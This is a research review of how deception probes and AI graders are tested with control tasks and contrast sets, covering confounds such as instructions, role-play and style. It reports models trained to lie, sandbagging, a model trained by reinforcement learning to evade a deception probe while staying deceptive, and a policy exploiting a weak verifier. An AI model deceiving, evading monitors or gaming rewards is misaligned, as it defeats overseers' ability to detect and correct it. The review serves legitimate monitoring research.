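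Fitting a probe on ally trials doesn't always lead to an inverted score. In two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-fitted probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In another test, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and fitted two probes on ally trials, one with a reference wording and the other with a second wording. Both probes correctly labelled every held-out ally trial with the second wording, but on the same rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.986 and the second 0.080. Measuring accuracy on ally trials, the kind of data the developer had, would not have revealed this difference.

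Jayabahu lists three controls for the main result, and none uses random labels. One removes a direction linked to the model's output, one is an argument that the probe can't succeed just by detecting a rival, and one checks that the model doesn't always use the same letter.

Von Klinski and colleagues found signs of the same confusion in probes from earlier research. They built a test in which the true answer breaks an instruction and the false answer follows it. For example, when the instruction is to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, the true answer is "(13)" and the false one is "[11]". A truth probe should score the true answer higher, but with one exception the earlier probes ranked the false answers higher, with AUROCs between 0.032 and 0.393 on Llama.

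The exception scored 0.956, but it had scored 0.196 on the characters' answers, so it seems to have been inverted throughout. The probe that had stayed stable when both answers followed the same prompt scored lowest, at 0.032, even though it was trained on 129,776 answers, the most of any probe in the study. Removing one confound had not removed the other, and more data of the same kind would probably not have helped.

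Other researchers have reported deception probes that score below chance. Kumar's instruction-based probe for Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 1.000 on its own kind of data and 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark in which the model's statement contradicts its own belief. Jayabahu doesn't claim that perfect aliasing caused results like this one, only that a score below chance is not enough to show that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

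### Honest text that looks deceptive

The opposite error is to flag text that deceives nobody. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One had learned from pairs of instructions and the other from role-play scenarios in which characters have a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues used only texts that they considered honest but that resemble deception. In one set, the model completes a sentence sarcastically. In another, it plays an actor who rehearses a student's invented excuse. They measured the false positive rate, the share of these honest texts that the probe flags:

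| Honest text | Probe trained on instructions | Probe trained on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, reciting a line | 87–100% | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% | 96% |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing or translating a lie | below 36% | below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false information or the subject of deception, rather than to an intention to deceive. No single one of these explains all the results in the table. The recited lines and the translated ones both come from characters who are lying, yet the probes flagged far more of the recited lines. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers averaged a probe's scores over the whole answer, and a translation or paraphrase sometimes includes harmless comments around the lie.

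False positive rates also depend on the threshold, and a set with only honest texts can't show whether real deception would score even higher. The test shows that these monitors would raise many false alarms on such texts. Gupta and colleagues report no random-label control, and a probe for sarcasm could easily pass such a control.

The two studies of characters also disagree about what a monitor should flag. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's false belief as honest, because the model is playing a part and isn't trying to fool the user. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false belief as a lie, because it contradicts what the default assistant would say and exposes the user to the same misinformation. A monitor that flags the peasant is therefore wrong by the first standard but right by the second. Developers can't use tests like these to choose the concept,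 so they have to decide first whether the monitor should detect falsehood or an intention to mislead.

Style can also be a confound. Kumar tested the Gemma 3 probes on eight styles, such as pirate talk, academic prose and slang, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples of each. Probes trained on ordinary text did much worse on these styles, and on the 27-billion-parameter model they fell to chance. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

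This is good evidence that the original failure came from narrow training data, because the larger model's representations still contained a usable signal. But honest and deceptive examples presumably still had different instructions in every style. If so, the improved probe may only be detecting the instruction in more styles.

### Judging a monitor where concept and confound come apart

All four studies suggest that developers need data in which the named concept and a likely confound don't always occur together. Jayabahu recommends fitting truth probes on honest and deceptive contexts together when both have labelled examples. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with other properties, and Kumar's experiments support using more varied styles. Gupta and colleagues want researchers to check a deception probe against statements that are false but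 not deceptive, such as sarcasm or honest mistakes.

For the deception monitor, that means filling the empty cells with transcripts in which the model disobeyed its script. Suppose the developer finds 20 in which it told the truth when instructed to lie, and 20 in which it lied when instructed to be honest. A monitor that detects lies with 96% accuracy should get about 38 of these 40 right, while an equally accurate detector of instructions to lie would get about two right.

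The developer should report the 40 transcripts separately. Adding them to 2,000 transcripts in which the labels agree lowers the instruction detector's overall accuracy only from 96% to about 94%, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Because there are so few, they should also come from many scenarios, since 20 runs of one script would show little about other scenarios.

The same idea can guide training. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own linear probe on simple facts, such as the locations of cities, and included questions where the system prompt tells the model always to give the wrong answer. For these questions, the true answer is unlikely and giving it would disobey the prompt, so a probe can't rely on likelihood or obedience to recognise it.

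On Llama, this probe had an AUROC of 0.980 when each answer followed its own prompt and 0.976 when both followed the character's prompt. It also scored 1.000 on the test with square brackets and on two others, one where the true answer is less likely than the false one and one where it contradicts a character's stated belief. Von Klinski and colleagues say the perfect scores are unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate these properties. The result on the 15 characters is more informative, since none of them appeared in training.

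Fitting a probe on both kinds of context requires labelled examples of deception, and Jayabahu points out that these may not exist for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. Researchers can create them by instructing the model to deceive, but then the probe may again track the instruction rather than the deception.

Natarajan and colleagues built probes for particular kinds of deception. They first trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the layer and the set of facts each explained less than 3%. A "deception" probe can therefore behave very differently depending on the two sentences its developer wrote for the instruction pair.

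They then wrote a pair of prompts for each of 16 types of deception from an existing taxonomy, including white lies, bluffing, concealment and forgery. They wrote seven more pairs for behaviour that isn't deceptive. These pairs allow a sharper test, because a probe for concealment should respond more to concealment than to bluffing, and more to concealment than the other probes do.

On ten existing datasets, the default honest–deceptive pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which Natarajan and colleagues chose using separate data, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best taxonomy probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. Some of the matches make sense. Prompts about concealment raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657 for sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised it from 0.374 to 0.697 on one part of MASK, where models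 face pressure to lie.

The 0.797 is too optimistic an estimate for a new dataset, because the researchers chose each winner by its score on the same data. They also tested the probes on synthetic data where the type of deception was known in advance, and the matching probe often beat the default one. That supports targeted probes, but beating the default probe is an easier test than responding most strongly to the type of deception a probe is meant to detect.

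Natarajan and colleagues compared their probes with the default pair and with probes trained directly on each evaluation dataset. Neither comparison uses random labels, but the second is still useful. The directly trained probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the representations evidently contained enough information to separate the examples. However, these probes could have relied on confounds within each dataset.

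### What a control task can still find

Hewitt and Liang built the control task to expose memorisation, so it would be unfair to blame selectivity for missing confounds. Testing on held-out data doesn't necessarily expose memorisation. Jayabahu, for example, split the game's trials at random and notes that the same prompt configuration may occur in both the training and the test data. A control task could give each recurring configuration a random label and measure how well a probe learns these labels. If control accuracy were high, the AUROC of 1.000 on rival trials would be weaker evidence that the probe works on new prompts.

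Another of Jayabahu's results suggests this concern is realistic. The probe that distinguished instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.989 was scored on episodes that also appeared in its training data. When Jayabahu held out both the episodes and the wordings of the instructions, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.95. The probe in this second test was also trained on fewer examples and fewer wordings, so memorisation may explain only part of the drop.

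Control tasks also take much less work, since the developer can reuse the stored representations. Von Klinski and colleagues needed a language model to write and revise questions, a second to judge the answers, and a person to check every question, label and answer they kept.

The best argument against relying only on contrast sets is that each one tests for a confound somebody thought of. Von Klinski and colleagues found that, on Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on the question "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three of their confound tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers both followed a character's prompt. They infer that there are probably more confounds they haven't identified.

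A control task wouldn't have found those confounds either. It can show that a probe recognises individual scenarios even if the developer doesn't know whether the probe uses their topic, names or length, because giving each scenario a random label measures all of these together. To test for a confound, the developer has to name the property first. Low selectivity is a reason to worry about memorisation, but a probe with high selectivity still needs to be tested on the contrast sets.

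It helps to run a control task first, because the developer already has the data and may learn that the split needs to change. Contrast sets take longer to build, so it makes sense to target the confounds that would do the most harm in deployment. For example, if most users of a system write fiction, a set of honest role-play is more useful than a set of sarcastic facts.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

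Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is present. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested whether networks encode properties that their training task doesn't require. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

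They built a version of the training data in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They built similar versions in which every subject or every object was singular. These "control datasets" differ from control tasks because they change the network's training data rather than the probe's labels.

After training, a probe with one hidden layer tried to predict the three properties from the network's representations of ordinary sentences. For a recurrent network that averages its outputs over the words, the accuracies in percent were:

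| Property | Property varied in the network's training data | Property was constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Chance accuracy is 50%, and the networks in both columns had training sets of the same size. In all four kinds of network that Ravichander and colleagues tried, making a property useless for the task lowered the probe's accuracy by less than 3 points. They also used different words to carry each property in the probe's training and test data, so memorising those words can't explain the results. They didn't run a random-label control on the probes, but high selectivity would not have changed the conclusion.

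Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same kind of network. That is still above chance, so a network may retain some information about a property by accident.

Barez and colleagues point out that this matters much less for a monitor that only flags text. The developer needs the signal to correlate with deception in deployment, whether or not removing the signal would change the model's behavior.

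It does matter if the developer wants to use the probe to change the model's behaviour. Jayabahu tried to make models more truthful by adding a probe's direction to their activations. In the Gemma model that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial found the true bit perfectly, but adding its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested. In a Gemma model that had only been instructed to deceive, the truth probe fitted on ally trials was the worse detector but changed the answers more. A larger push had some effect on a Qwen model, so the result is not the same everywhere. These experiments also push every answer in the same direction, so it is hard to tell whether the model uses the true bit or just becomes more likely to answer "1".

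The difference could also matter when a model keeps training. If the model doesn't need the information that a monitor reads, further training could change or remove it without visibly affecting the model's performance. The risk is greater if the training rewards the model for avoiding the monitor. Kumar describes an experiment in which Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner used reinforcement learning to train a model to avoid a probe. The probe's scores fell to chance while the model's outputs remained deceptive. According to Kumar, researchers in this area have tested only the probe that the model learned to avoid, so it is unclear whether a new probe could still have found the deception.

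## Applying control tasks to graders

A grader can reach high accuracy by memorising, just as a monitor can. Whether a control task can detect this depends on how much of the grader its developer trains, which may be a small layer on a frozen model, the whole network, or nothing. No published study seems to run the full test on a grader, although several recent experiments cover parts of it.

### A scoring layer on a frozen model

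The simplest trained grader is a probe, a small layer that scores a prompt and response from a frozen language model's representation of them. *Control the Temperature* (2025) describes such a classifier, which predicts how risky it is to pick the next token at random. On school maths problems it was 93% accurate, but its AUROC was only 0.73. This suggests that one label was much more common than the other, so a control task would have to keep the same label balance.

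The rest of the probe test applies unchanged. The developer gives each prompt a random verdict, "pass" or "fail", trains a new layer on the stored representations, and scores it on held-out responses to the same prompts. This requires several responses to each prompt, so that the random labels repeat. *Cosine Misleads* uses a similar control, giving each question about an image a random answer from A to D. Selectivity was above 25 points at the position where the models produce their answer, and below 10 points at an earlier position where they feed a vector back to themselves.

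Probes can also monitor a grader. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) studies language models that judge which of two answers is better. Four small judges changed their verdict on 19 to 47 of 100 pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and on none when asked again in the same order. A linear probe on the activations of one judge, Qwen3-4B, predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.762, compared with 0.668 for a baseline that combined six simpler features. If several pairs share a question, a control task that gives each question a random label would show how well such a probe can do by recognising the question.

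### Training the whole network

Fine-tuning the whole network gives a grader far more capacity, because the representation can adapt to the labels too. The classic evidence, which Hewitt and Liang cite, is *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each training image a random label and trained standard image classifiers without changing their settings. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a network with about 1.6 million weights fitted 100% of the training labels, whether they were random or true. Its test accuracy was 86% after training on true labels and 10%, which is chance, after training on random ones. A larger network fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

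Regularisation did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. The larger network still fitted about 90% of them with regularisation on, although another network, AlexNet, failed to learn them with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labelling of *n* examples, each described by *d* numbers. For 2,000 responses of 4,096 numbers each, that is 8,096 weights. A language model with 8 billion parameters has about a million times as many.

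Each image had its own random label, so the experiment lacks the repeated unit that a control task needs. But it suggests that a fully fine-tuned grader will probably learn a control task's random verdicts well if it is trained for long enough, even if it has also learned the real criterion. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) infers from the same experiment that deep networks generalise well on natural data without being simple, even in effect. As with probes, high control accuracy is therefore a reason to test a fine-tuned grader on new prompts rather than to reject it.

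Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, connect this work to probing. They trained an image classifier on true labels and attached a single extra layer to predict a random label for each training image. The layer's errors did not influence the rest of the network. By the end of training, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. When they trained the same layer on an untrained, frozen network, it failed to predict them.

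Becker and colleagues conclude that the network memorises individual images while it learns the true labels. Training may instead make images easier to tell apart in general, including images the network has never seen. Both explanations are consistent with the layer doing better at greater depth. Either way, a developer who fine-tunes a grader and then retrains only its last layer on random verdicts isn't testing the grader's full capacity, because the rest of the network can't adapt to the new labels.

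Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes each table of weights and learns a low-rank correction to it. According to *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026), a rank-*r* correction to a *d* × *k* table has about *r*(*d* + *k* − *r*) degrees of freedom, while full fine-tuning has *dk*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 table and rank 8, that is 65,472 instead of about 16.8 million. For classification, the paper presents its bound as only a qualitative guide. A language model also has many such tables, so even a LoRA grader may be able to memorise a few thousand verdicts.

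### A control task for a fine-tuned grader

For a grader that passes or fails single responses, the developer can choose the prompt, the topic or the author (the person or model that wrote the response) as the repeated unit. The developer assigns each unit one random verdict and trains a second grader on these verdicts from the real grader's starting checkpoint, with the same settings and number of steps. The developer then calculates selectivity on held-out responses from the same units.

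Reward models usually need a different kind of random label, because they learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for response *y* to prompt *x*, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that people prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂ as

σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))

where σ turns a difference of 0 into 0.5 and a difference of 2 into about 0.88. A random verdict for the whole prompt would raise or lower both scores equally and cancel out. The developer could instead give each prompt a random rule, such as "the longer response wins" or "the shorter response wins". Hewitt and Liang solved a similar problem this way when they gave each word type an attachment rule instead of a fixed position.

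If authors are the unit, the developer can rank them at random and have the higher-ranked author win every pair. This works only when the two responses in a pair have different authors. In PRISM, a dataset of human preferences, the responses to a user's first message come from 21 models, but later in a conversation both responses come from the same model.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model separately on each of 25 random subsets of the data. Each pair of responses was in 20 of the subsets. They defined memorisation of a pair as the average probability the model gave to the preferred response when the pair was in its training data, minus the average when it was not.

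In PRISM, the strongest predictor of this difference was which models had written the responses. The reward models favoured responses from certain models and did much worse on unseen pairs where people had preferred a response from a less favoured model. They also partly memorised such pairs in the training data. In a second dataset, pairs from users with at most a secondary education had high memorisation scores. Most of these users came from a separate recruitment wave, so Verhoeven and colleagues think the models had memorised a trait of that group.

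This method gives stronger evidence about a particular grader than a control task does, because it measures what the reward model actually memorised. But a control task needs fewer training runs. A grader's reliance on who wrote a text matters most when it is used to help train a new model, because the grader has never seen that model's writing.

The training budget can change the result considerably. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on Cohere's model of that name, says that the reward models memorised heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data, so the developers used each dataset only once. Zhang and colleagues' networks began to fit random labels only after several passes. A grader trained for one pass might therefore have low control accuracy for prompts that occur in only a few pairs, but high control accuracy for authors that occur in thousands.

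### Reward models trained on random preferences

Researchers have trained reward models on random labels, but without a unit that repeats across examples. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 0% to 50% of pairs, chosen at random, and trained two kinds of model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. At 50%, the labels carry no information about which response people preferred, and accuracy on held-out pairs fell to chance.

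Even so, the scores were not random. Their correlation with response length was 0.16 in the clean condition and 0.39 when 50% of the labels were swapped. (The paper writes the first as *r* and the second as *ρ*, so they may be different kinds of correlation.) The models evidently had a tendency to score by length that did not come from the preferences. A developer who runs a control task should therefore check what the control grader's scores correlate with, as well as its accuracy.

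Wu also found that the smaller model was still more than 61% accurate with 30% of its labels flipped. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had reported that reward models lose little accuracy when 30% to 40% of their labels are flipped. This shows that accuracy is a poor indicator of label quality, but it doesn't show how much a reward model can memorise.

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) describes a more careful way to randomise labels, though for ordinary language models rather than graders. A student model learns from a teacher's choices, and a control student learns from reassigned choices. The reassignment keeps the same set of output tokens and the same rate of unexpected choices at each level of difficulty, but agrees with the teacher on only half the prompts. Random verdicts for a grader could match difficulty in the same way, so that the control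 differs from the real task only in its labels.

### Judges that only receive instructions

A language model that acts as a judge usually gets its criterion in a prompt. Nobody trains it on verdicts for the task, so there are no labels to randomise and no memorisation for a control task to measure. (A prompt with graded examples is an exception, since a developer could randomise the verdicts in those.)

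The nearest substitute is to change the criterion. The developer runs the judge on the same responses with the real criterion and with another one, then counts how often the two verdicts agree. Suppose the real criterion is "names a correct starting dose":

| Substitute | Example | Agreement if the judge follows its criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | "Grade this response" | No fixed value, because good responses often meet the real criterion too |
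| Arbitrary or mismatched | "Recommends a hotel near the station" | About what the two pass rates alone would produce |
| Reversed | "Does not name a correct starting dose" | 0% |

The pass rates matter because two unrelated sets of verdicts can agree often by chance. If the judge passes 80% of responses under each criterion, independent verdicts agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time.

Selectivity compares two trained classifiers, while this substitute compares one judge's verdicts under different criteria to show how much they depend on the criterion. It needs no correct labels, so it can't show that the verdicts are right. A judge could change its verdicts substantially whenever the criterion changes and still misapply every criterion.

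*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published test. The researchers used a language model to reverse the pass-or-fail criteria that clinicians had written for 1,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, then checked the results by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should have changed every verdict, but it changed only 16.8% on responses from Gemma and 32.2% on responses from Llama.

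Some of these failures may not be errors by the judge. If the reversal of "recommends seeing a doctor" is "advises against seeing a doctor", a response that never mentions doctors fails both criteria. Bagaria and colleagues also kept the criterion fixed and compared two responses, one written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. The judge gave the expected pair of verdicts in only 37.7% of 493 cases, which suggests it was weak at the task in general. It is a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so larger, newer judges may do better.

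They also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, without the responses. Its scores were always above 0.5 and sometimes above 0.8. This is weaker evidence of a fault because some criteria are harder to meet, and even a perfect judge would fail more responses on those.

Other studies use empty or mismatched inputs. *AIR* (2025), which compares ways of annotating preference data, includes a condition in which the judge scores responses without guidelines. *Poolwise* (2026) applies the idea to reward models, which are given the user's prompt but no written criterion. It replaces every prompt with one generic instruction, or with the wrong prompt, and scores the same responses again. One of its measures is the share of responses that score higher with their own prompt than with any of four wrong ones, which would be 20% by chance. Neither test requires retraining.

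High agreement between criteria can be legitimate, since well-argued essays also tend to be well organised. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) removes much of this effect by accounting for each essay's overall quality. Across 12 judges, the remaining correlation between criteria averaged 0.264. Some trained human raters showed almost none, but others showed about as much as the judges. A developer could therefore give human raters the same substitute criteria to learn how much agreement to expect.

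*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests judges by editing the responses instead of the criterion. Seven judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only the style changed, but 0.319 for responding when the property they were judging changed, so consistent verdicts are weak evidence that a judge tracks its criterion.

Agreement with people isn't enough either. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines cases where one response is better on some criteria, the other is better on the rest, and the instructions don't rank the criteria. A judge may pick the same winner as a person, but the instructions can't have determined that choice. In 29.8% of these cases with real responses, the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol didn't state how it had settled the conflict.

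### Errors that leave no trace in the training record

A grader's verdicts can also be wrong in a way that no random-label test can reveal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning in which an automatic verifier rewards a model's answers, for example by running a program against a few tests. The verifier accepts every correct answer, by assumption, but also accepts some wrong answers that exploit a gap in the check.

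The training record contains the prompts, answers and verdicts, as well as the model's weights and gradients. Suppose the correct and exploiting answers swapped roles, so that the accepted answers that were right became wrong and vice versa. The verifier would still accept both groups, so the model would receive the same rewards and make the same updates, and the record would have the same probability distribution. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor that relies only on this record can detect whether any accepted answers are wrong. Even when some are known to be wrong, such a monitor isn't guaranteed to label a given accepted answer correctly.

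A control task on this record has the same limit, because neither the verifier's verdicts nor the random labels depend on which accepted answers are correct. The labels fit two different properties equally well, as with the instruction to lie and the lie itself.

In one experiment, a small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right final digits and a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Anyone who knew the rules could have found the errors by reading the answers, but not from the verdicts alone.

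Moya and colleagues use audits to check whether accepted answers are correct. When they corrected training using audits of all accepted answers, 97.2% of the answers were correct, and when they audited only a quarter of them, 95.2% were. The correction aims to make accepted errors less likely without making correct answers less likely, which they call "selective control". Despite the name, this is unrelated to selectivity or control tasks. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the audits cover every kind of accepted error the model produces, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows what the verifier misses.
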